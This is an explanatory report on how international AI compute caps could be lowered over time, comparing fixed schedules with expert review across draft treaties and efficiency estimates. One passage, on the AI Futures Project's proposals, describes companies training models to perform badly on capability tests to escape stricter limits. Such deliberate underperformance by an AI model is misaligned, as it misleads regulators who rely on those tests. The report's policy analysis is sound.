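# Lowering AI compute caps by fixed schedule or by expert review

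## Why a compute cap loosens over time, and two ways to lower it

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of arithmetic that a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Supporters want governments to impose one so that nobody builds a model more capable, and possibly more dangerous, than the world can handle. But researchers keep finding ways to get a better model out of the same amount of arithmetic, so an unchanged cap permits more capable models every year. To hold capability roughly level, governments have to lower the cap. They can write a fixed schedule of reductions into the agreement in advance, or they can use expert review, in which a technical body studies the evidence at intervals and resets the cap.

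### What the cap counts

A model consists largely of a long list of numbers called parameters. Training runs data through them and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Each addition or multiplication along the way is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the model's training compute is the total number of these operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers instead quote speed, in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

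At that rate, a single chip could have trained OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, in less than a day. Training it took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (Bhatia, *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, 2026). GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ in 2026, or about five million chip-weeks. These are outside estimates by the research group Epoch AI (Info Data, *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?*, 2026).

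The count also depends on which stages of training it includes. After pre-training, the main run, developers refine a model with further rounds that usually add only about 1% to the total. Heim and Koessler would exclude these rounds because developers repeat them many times on the same model, while the EU's AI Act counts them. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that refinement can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. Better refinement techniques can therefore make a model permitted under a cap more capable while barely raising its FLOP count.

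### Why compute stands in for capability

Scaling laws are measured relationships between training compute and loss, the amount of error in a model's predictions. More compute gives lower loss, lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm. These relationships are all imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

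Training compute, measured in FLOP, is useful to limit because people can know it before a model exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, would prefer to limit capability directly. But as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate FLOP beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data, and has a strong commercial reason to do so before paying for a large run. Inspectors can check the total by monitoring chips, without seeing the developer's algorithms.

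Larger models are not always more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed compared with a smaller model from Anthropic, and that GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT being about a hundred times larger than the last. A model's training compute is also uncertain without inspection. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a survey that ends around mid-2025, and labels many of the estimates speculative. The probable range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of four. A cap would need monitored chips because it could not rely on such rough estimates.

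### Caps and trigger thresholds

Most of the compute numbers that governments have written into law are trigger thresholds, above which training stays lawful but legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and secure it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it. MIRI's proposed agreement would set a true cap by prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size costs around a million dollars.

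Heim and Koessler think compute should only be a first filter for picking out models to study more closely, and that such a crude measure should not generally determine what a developer must ultimately do. This is an argument against having caps at all. MIRI's point about timing is a natural reply, because filtering models and then testing them assumes that it is safe to train them first.

The difference also affects which way the number should move. A trigger threshold tends to come under pressure to rise because more models cross it over time. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to cope with the growing number of models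 or raise the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assumes that the 10²⁶ trigger will rise so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. Heim and Koessler would also have regulators raise the threshold if they learn that models just above it are harmless.

None of this applies to a cap meant to hold capability steady. Such a cap shouldn't be raised just because many developers are close to it. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that the cap must come down if better methods make a catastrophically dangerous model possible below it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes FLOP per dollar from performance per FLOP. Only gains in performance per FLOP loosen the cap itself. Cheaper chips let more developers reach the cap, which makes it harder to police, but each developer still gets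 the same model from the same FLOP.

### Effective compute and the basic model

Training efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Effective compute is training FLOP multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since that date, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, because a developer using the old methods would have needed that much to match the result. The gain depends on how one measures the result, and researchers have not agreed on a measure.

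Let *C*₀ be the cap on the day an agreement starts, and let the schedule divide it by *d* every year. After *t* years the cap is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *d*ᵗ

Let training efficiency multiply by *a* every year, starting from 1, so that *A*(*t*) = *a*ᵗ. The effective compute that the agreement allows is then

*C*(*t*) × *A*(*t*) = *C*₀ × (*a*/*d*)ᵗ

Everything hangs on the ratio of *a* to *d*. With a cap that never moves (*d* = 1) and efficiency that triples yearly, the limit is 243 times looser after five years. A schedule that divides the cap by three each year gives these results over the same five years:

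| Yearly gain in efficiency (*a*) | Cap after five years | Efficiency after five years | Effective compute allowed, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *C*₀ / 243 | 32 | about 0.13 |
| 3 | *C*₀ / 243 | 243 | 1 |
| 10 | *C*₀ / 243 | 100,000 | about 411 |

A fixed schedule holds the limit at the same level of capability only while the drafters' guess about efficiency growth is right, and any error compounds. Suppose they assume that efficiency will triple each year. If it only doubles, the agreement eventually forbids models far weaker than those it first allowed. If it grows tenfold each year, the cap has almost no effect by the fifth year. The rate is hard to guess because the estimates Barnett cites range from 3 to 60 times a year.

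The model also assumes that *a* is constant, which is unlikely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms, so restricting compute may slow the gains that the schedule has to offset. A schedule based on the rate before the agreement would then lower the cap too fast. Automating AI research has the opposite effect and could make efficiency grow faster than it ever has.

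Monitoring also limits how far the cap can fall. MIRI would leave runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored so that hobbyists and ordinary users do not break the rules by accident. A cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year would reach that level in a little over four years. After that, either monitoring must extend to much smaller computers or the cap must stop falling.

### The same model with a review body

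Under expert review nobody has to guess *a* years ahead. The parties agree on a target *T*, the effective compute they are willing to allow. At each review, on date *s*, the review body estimates how far efficiency has risen since the reference date and sets the cap at *T* divided by that estimate, written *Â*(*s*). Until the next review the cap stays put while efficiency goes on rising, so the effective compute allowed at a later date *t* is

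*T* × [*A*(*s*) / *Â*(*s*)] × [*A*(*t*) / *A*(*s*)]

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the drift since the review. Suppose efficiency grows tenfold a year, the body meets annually, and its estimate is half the true figure. Developers then get twice the target on the day of the reset and twenty times the target just before the next one. An error of a factor of two is plausible. When Epoch AI inferred raw training compute from test scores, for models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

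Twenty times the target is a poor result, but it does not grow from one review to the next. With the same efficiency growth, the threefold schedule passes twenty times the target after about two and a half years and continues to loosen. The ranking reverses when efficiency grows more slowly. If it grows fourfold a year, the threefold schedule is only about 4.2 times too loose after five years, while the annual review, with the same halved estimate, allows eight times the target at the end of every cycle. So a slightly wrong schedule can do better than a review based on mediocre evidence, at least for some years.

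More frequent meetings shrink the drift. Heim and Koessler recommend re-examining a threshold at least every couple of months, and over two months even tenfold annual growth in efficiency adds only about 47%. Meeting more often doesn't reduce the estimation error, which stays bounded only if the body measures efficiency afresh against the reference date. If it instead estimates each year's gain and multiplies the results together, estimates that are 20% too low every year leave the cap about three times too loose after five years.

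### The case for each method

Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds that regulators update from thresholds that change automatically by rule. Their example of a rule sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. This threshold would rise as the largest run grows, so it suits a trigger. A fixed schedule is the equivalent rule for a cap that must fall.

The attraction of a fixed schedule is mostly political. Developers plan training runs well ahead, and a schedule tells them what will be legal when their next data centre opens. Once the agreement is in force, companies and governments have no recurring decision to lobby over. The cap keeps falling unless someone persuades the parties to reopen the text. Inspectors only have to count FLOP, whereas a review body needs to know how good each developer's methods have become, which is proprietary information.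 Heim and Koessler warn that publishing effective compute could expose a company's progress and intensify competition, and they advise regulators against using the measure for now. The drafters of a schedule can also choose a steep decline from the start, accepting the loss of some benefits in exchange for safety.

The case for expert review starts from uncertainty about where to set the cap. MIRI says that its numbers are a best guess, that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would take, and that negotiators should be able to change the numbers. It expects that forecasts from scaling laws could become much more reliable if a halt stopped progress in algorithms and data, but a schedule fixed beforehand could not take those forecasts into account. The danger posed by a given capability may also change. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast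 a threshold must fall, because society may get better at defending itself.

Lowering a cap too fast disrupts legitimate work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute that harmful campaigns need with the compute used for ordinary academic and business work, and found that thresholds low enough to block the campaigns would disrupt much of that work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that governments can readily update, so that they do not become rigid.

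It is less clear what a review body would do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose regular expert panels but concede that this leaves open how a panel would choose the number. They suggest using a broad set of capability tests. When a model matches an earlier score with less compute, the panel would adjust the threshold. They would also add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

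Four questions matter when comparing the designs. The first is how much extra capability developers can gain when efficiency jumps, before the cap is adjusted. The second is whether anyone can estimate efficiency well enough to do better than a timetable. The third is who controls the expert body, since whoever appoints the experts or supplies their data may be able to steer the cap. The fourth is which cap applies when the parties cannot agree. A schedule keeps lowering the cap, but a review that needs everyone's consent may leave it unchanged. If efficiency triples each year, five years of deadlock would then make the cap 243 times looser.

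## What the draft AI treaties say about changing the cap

Nearly every published plan for a global compute cap accepts that the cap will have to change. The plans are much vaguer about who changes it and by what vote. They also differ on which cap applies when the decision-makers fail to agree.

### A yearly conference without a voting rule

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, published a draft treaty in 2023 that sets a compute cap and a lower trigger threshold. Governments would have to prohibit the development and use of any AI system above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the trigger threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the cap, they would have to regulate developers, who would need to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and security rules.

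Article III calls for a conference in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the cap. It also states that dangerous AI will need less computing power as algorithms and prompting techniques improve, so the cap is expected to fall, but it doesn't specify how fast. Article X, on review conferences, only has the parties "discuss possible changes" to the two numbers. No article provides for a majority, a quorum or an amendment procedure. The most likely reading is that both numbers stand until all the parties agree to change them, which would let a single government keep the current cap in place. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a cap left unchanged for three years becomes 27 times looser in effect.

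Under Article VI, an international agency would eventually adjust both numbers, but the parties only promise to negotiate its creation in good faith. The article's one condition is that lifting the cap requires compelling evidence that the agency can build human-level AI safely. There is no such test for lowering the cap, and no rule on whether the yearly conference could overrule the agency.

Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, calls the agency MAGIC, for Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). One of its main jobs would be to set and update the cap, again starting from 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, MAGIC would also be the only institution allowed to develop models above the cap. This monopoly might give it reasons besides safety to keep the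 cap low.

### Two vetoes and a thirty-day limit

The fullest draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

Article II sets three limits. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing one. The second limit exists because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they can stop people from changing them much. The third limit is 10²² FLOP, above which a developer must show inspectors its training code and data and wait for written permission.

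The review body is the Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General serves a four-year term. An Executive Council sits above it, with the United States and China as its two founding members. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer governments have to consent. Each Council member can veto any decision of the Technical Body.

The articles support two readings of how an ordinary change to the cap is made. Articles IV and XIV let the Technical Body modify the thresholds subject to veto, which suggests that a change takes effect unless the United States or China objects. Article III has the Technical Body propose changes and requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions, which suggests that both governments must approve. If one government doesn't respond, the change would take effect under the first reading but not under the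 second. Under both readings, either government can keep the existing cap by objecting.

The draft also lets the Director-General change a threshold immediately, outside the normal review, where inaction would pose a security risk. This emergency revision expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and again each member has a veto.

Suppose a new method triples training efficiency, and the Director-General cuts the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to keep the allowed capability the same. If only one of the United States and China approves the cut, the cap returns to 10²⁴ FLOP after thirty days and allows three times as much effective compute as it did before the new method. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General may then issue the same cut again.

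If the emergency change had raised the cap, its lapse would lower it again. But while efficiency is rising, the Technical Body will mostly need to make cuts, so deadlock tends to favour the higher cap. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. The rule does make the thresholds harder to raise, but leaving them unchanged while efficiency rises also relaxes the limit on capability.

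If the Council deadlocks, developers would not automatically be allowed every run under the old cap. The draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10²² FLOP in writing, and either side may refuse. A government that failed to get the cap lowered could therefore block individual runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, including its rival's, and so impose a lower cap by itself. Scher and colleagues don't propose using the inspectors this way, and a government that tried it should expect retaliation. The Technical Body can also pause a monitored run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities.

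Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may gather evidence for revisions by testing models that developers train within the limits, to learn what capability a given amount of FLOP now produces. The article sets no timetable for these tests. The only scheduled part of the revision process is a general review conference every three years. If efficiency tripled each year, it would rise 27-fold between conferences, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

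### Stopping efficiency from rising

The cap in the MIRI agreement can be revised slowly because the agreement is also meant to stop training efficiency from rising. If efficiency never grows (*a* = 1 in the earlier model), a fixed cap holds capability steady. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Article IV adds a list of permitted techniques, and inspectors must check that every training run above 10²² FLOP uses only those. MIRI expects the list to include algorithms that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones, so an unfamiliar method in a training run would be evidence of forbidden research.

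Scher and colleagues give three reasons for a research ban. First, if the compute needed keeps falling at its historical rate of about threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. It is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to do so anyway. Second, the compute needed sometimes drops suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A research ban aims to prevent such drops, while a cap can only be revised after they happen. Third, researchers might build AI without deep learning, the neural-network approach behind today's models. The alternative would probably need far less compute, so a FLOP cap would offer little protection.

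Some research could evade the ban, and nobody would check techniques below 10²² FLOP. MIRI calls it a gamble that illicit research won't make superintelligence possible with so little compute. Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may be impossible to stop, so they keep the tests in Article XIII.

Governments will also want to revise the list of techniques. Adding a technique raises the capability developers can get from each FLOP, which loosens the cap without changing the number. The Technical Body can add techniques subject to the same two vetoes. Deadlock over an addition keeps the technique off the list and the limit tight, whereas deadlock over the cap makes it hard to lower. Deadlock is therefore a fairly small risk to the agreement if the research ban works, but a serious one if the ban fails.

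Training also becomes more efficient before any ban begins. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the compute of near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to leave room for better algorithms. MIRI imagined the agreement starting one or two years later. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and MIRI noted that recent data pointed to faster growth. Matching DeepSeek-V3 wouldn't by itself make a model dangerous, but negotiators who adopted the 2025 number today would allow more capable models than it allowed when it was drafted.

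### Letting measured gains move the cap

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose capability tests whose results would trigger revisions to the cap. For example, if a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP matched a model that had needed 6 × 10²³, a panel could divide the cap by three, although they don't specify how large the cut should be relative to the efficiency gain. A year without progress would bring no cut, whereas a fixed schedule would lower the cap anyway.

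However, the panel could lower the cap only after someone had discovered a more efficient method, and it would learn of the discovery only if it could test the resulting model. A developer with a better method has a reason to hide it. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject using capability tests as the limit itself, because tests can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. Using tests to adjust a FLOP cap is easier, since the panel only has to judge whether two models perform about equally well.

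The proposal calls for regulators to be able to act fast, and cites the European Commission's power to update the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. It specifies neither a vote nor an interval for changing the cap under a global agreement. The starting cap is also uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists this one with a strict limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the proposal itself gives 10²⁵ only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the 2026 listing may reflect what the group had in mind.

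Aguirre (2025), in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much higher starting cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for training, and a second limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. The training cap would have permitted even GPT-6 Astra, which took slightly less compute to train.

Aguirre's proposal begins with an American pause on runs above the cap, followed by licensing and then a treaty that creates an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency sets limits in discussion with the member states, and these then have legal force in each state. It may lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. It may raise the cap only if that is safe, and Aguirre suggests a standard close to provable guarantees. This leans towards a review that can only tighten the cap. The proposal has no voting rule, so it isn't clear whether a member state could block a cut.

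Aguirre's way of counting compute also removes part of the problem. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Most counts would include only the compute used to train the small model, but Aguirre would add the compute used to train the large one. Under this rule, distillation would no longer let developers train more capable models under the same cap, though better algorithms still would.

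### Growth limits and time lags

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published two sets of ideas in the summer of 2026. The first, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the recommendation as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries scale up slowly and openly.

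In the scenario, the participating countries cap their total production of robots and AI computing power at fourfold growth a year. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips, and permits have become an expensive constraint on industry. In their introduction to a podcast about the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox say the economy still roughly doubles every year.

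This fixed schedule rises, and it limits chip production instead of the size of a training run. Fourfold annual growth multiplies yearly production by 1,024 in five years. If training efficiency also tripled every year, the effective compute of each year's new chips would grow about 250,000-fold in that time. So the plan, like the MIRI agreement, depends on slowing algorithmic progress, but it does so by different means. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the learned parameters. A company that must publish its discoveries shares them with every competitor and has less reason to pay for them.

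The second set came in August 2026, a week after more than a thousand AI company employees signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers tentative options for US law, two of which closely match the choice between expert review and a fixed rule.

Under one draft treaty, companies must spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The government measures the capability of the best models, including unreleased ones, and adjusts the percentages. Companies could train their models to do badly on the tests to avoid stricter percentages. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by reviewing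 the companies' research.

The alternative is a fixed time lag. Companies may use an AI model to help with AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. Auditors have to recognise AI research, but nobody has to estimate training efficiency. The government could lengthen or shorten the lag based on its capability measurements, but even an unchanged lag adjusts to the pace of progress. If efficiency triples yearly, a nine-month-old model trails the newest methods by a factor of about 2.3. If efficiency grows tenfold yearly, the factor is about 5.6. The lag therefore holds companies back more when progress is fast, whereas a fixed FLOP cap loses its effect sooner. This is an advantage over a timetable of FLOP cuts, although the lag does not limit the size of new models.

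The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk to either option. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would enforce the limit, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. But the project concedes that companies would press the assessors to lower their estimates, and that a hostile or incompetent government could misuse such a subjective system more easily than a numerical rule. It also expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on assessors than one government would have choosing them.

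### No draft has a falling schedule

None of the proposals above, including those from 2026, sets a schedule for lowering the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten say the threshold must come down over time as algorithms improve, but they give no rate. They leave the institutions that would manage the reductions, and the policies that might slow them, to later research.

Drafters have not agreed on where a schedule would start, either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal to reserve everything above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory, while Aguirre's cap is 10²⁷, ten thousand times higher. A schedule that cut the cap threefold each year would take more than eight years to cover that range. Miotti's proposed cap has also risen. Koopmanschap and Barten list a strict limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, which is a thousand times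 the cap in the 2023 treaty. With a gap this wide, the starting cap could matter more than the method of revising it for most of the first decade.

A steep schedule would also be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, but at 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and each cut to the cap would let smaller sites break it too. Monitored chips are less of a problem, because inspectors know where they are whatever the cap.

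The table compares the terms for changing each limit. It omits Plan A, which is a scenario and not a draft agreement.

| Proposal | Starting number | Who may change it | How often | Vote | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Cap 10²⁴ FLOP; trigger 10²¹ | Conference of the parties, later an agency | Review at least yearly | None given | Probably the old number |
| Scher and colleagues | Cap 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for existing models); trigger 10²² | Technical Body; Director-General in an emergency | At any time; general review every three years | US and China each have a veto | Old number; emergency changes lapse after 30 days |
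| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | Regulators, with an expert panel | Regularly, and when a model matches an older one with less compute | None given | None given |
| Aguirre | Cap 10²⁷ FLOP | International agency, in discussion with member states | No interval given | None given | None given |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for safety | US government | As capability measurements come in | One government decides | Current shares, by implication |
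| AI Futures Project, time lag | Nine months | US government | No interval given; capability measurements could prompt a change | One government decides | Current lag, by implication |

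## Measuring effective compute: the evidence a review would use

A technical body that resets a compute cap needs an estimate of how fast training efficiency is rising. Published estimates for language models range from under 2× to about 60× a year. At 60× a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP within two years to offset the gains, and a single A100 chip could perform that much computation in under two weeks.

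Outsiders need each model's release date, training compute and some measure of its capability. In a February 2026 review of the field for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that training compute is often unknown and that capability tests soon become too easy for new models. Most estimates use data on a few dozen to a few hundred models. A few researchers have instead trained small models under controlled conditions.

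### The least compute that reaches a given level

The most direct method is to fix a level of capability and track the smallest training run that has reached it. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in a year, efficiency at that level has risen tenfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, applies this to models released between 2023 and 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used tests. Each capability level has a separate line and rate. The mean of these rates, using weights Scher chose by judgement, is nearly 60× per year, while the median is 16×. Taking earlier research into account, Scher expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

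Two of Alibaba's Qwen models illustrate these rates. Qwen2.5-72B took roughly 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produces several times as much text, so each use takes extra compute, which offsets part of the saving in training.

The method's weakness is that only a handful of models determine each line. One capability level in Scher's data shows a gain of 30,000 times a year. Ho gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times. Progress was obviously not that fast, and the figure is so high because Grok 4 had used a lot of compute for its level.

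*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains why record-setting models make a poor basis for a trend. A record depends partly on how many models people happened to train at that size, how hard they tuned them, and whether test questions leaked into the training data. The paper instead fits a high percentile of the scores at each level of compute, which gives a steadier curve. A regulator might still care about the extremes, since the most efficient developer would be the first to train something dangerous under the cap, and a percentile curve can leave out that developer's models along with the flukes.

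### Fitting a statistical model

The other approach fits an equation linking compute, date and performance across all the models at once. The commonly quoted rate of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted such an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 6.3 times a year. A later calculation with updated data widened that range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

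Their equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods on any given date. Ho now calls this "clearly false" and accepts that correcting it might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, whereas improvements shared by the whole industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the period studied. At threefold growth a year, a factor of 61 is a lead of almost four years. A review body therefore has to decide whose efficiency to measure, because a cap based on the average developer would be far too loose for the most efficient one.

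Tests cause trouble too. A test that GPT-2 could partly pass is useless for comparing today's models, because they all get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by assuming that

expected score = *S*(*α* × (*θ* − *D*))

Here *θ* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *α* governs how sharply scores rise with capability, and *S* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as results from enough other models link those tests.

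To get from capability to efficiency, they use a second equation, in which *F* is training FLOP and the logarithm is natural:

*θ* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

The constant *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With *k* = 0.168 and Δ*b* = 0.297, that factor is about 6.

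The estimated gain then depends on *k*. Measuring *k* requires models of different sizes built with the same methods and data. Ho and colleagues had enough information on only twelve such models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies a gain of 5 times a year, the second 4 times and the third 20 times. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the third figure is so much higher. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

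Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is the closest existing tool to what a review body would need, but it measures capability, not efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared and that the compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. The dashboard gives no rate for training efficiency.

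A single score also hides differences between skills that could matter for safety. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If the parties mostly fear cyberattacks, they might want a cap that tracks efficiency at hacking, which could rise faster or slower than average efficiency.

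The index might also help detect faster capability growth. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of growth within two to three months. But when they simulated steady growth, the same procedure raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They suggest using it to flag cases for investigation. In today's data, an acceleration could come from larger training runs. Under a cap, training runs for the best permitted models would no longer be growing, so an acceleration among those models would point more directly to better methods.

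### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments avoid much of the guesswork because the researchers know exactly how much compute they used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced components of a small modern language model one at a time with their older equivalents, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much.

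They also compared a model with all the modern improvements to an LSTM, the standard type of language model before the transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9 because many of the improvements overlap. A review body that multiplied together the savings claimed in research papers would therefore cut the cap too far.

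Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment on data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building models and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the six years, better data increased effective compute by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together increased it by a factor of about 15 (1.57 per year), well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate factors.

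That is about half the usual threefold rate, and Patel and Han offer several reasons. They tested only public data and recipes, they measured performance on fairly easy questions, and many innovations may help only in larger models. Their largest runs also used a hundred thousand times less compute than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow.

### Efficiency gains grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues found direct evidence that the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. The advantage was 7.9 times at a level of performance that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times at a higher level. (Epoch AI's review gives figures from an earlier version of the paper: 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.) Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2017, the advantage is about 77 times, over ten times the estimate that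 MIRI's draft agreement cites for the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute typical of notable models in 2023. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both help large runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period could be as little as 20 times.

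These figures come from a long extrapolation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five or six orders of magnitude short of the runs they are supposed to describe. A small error in the slope would shift the totals a lot, although the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the slope difference by 25%.

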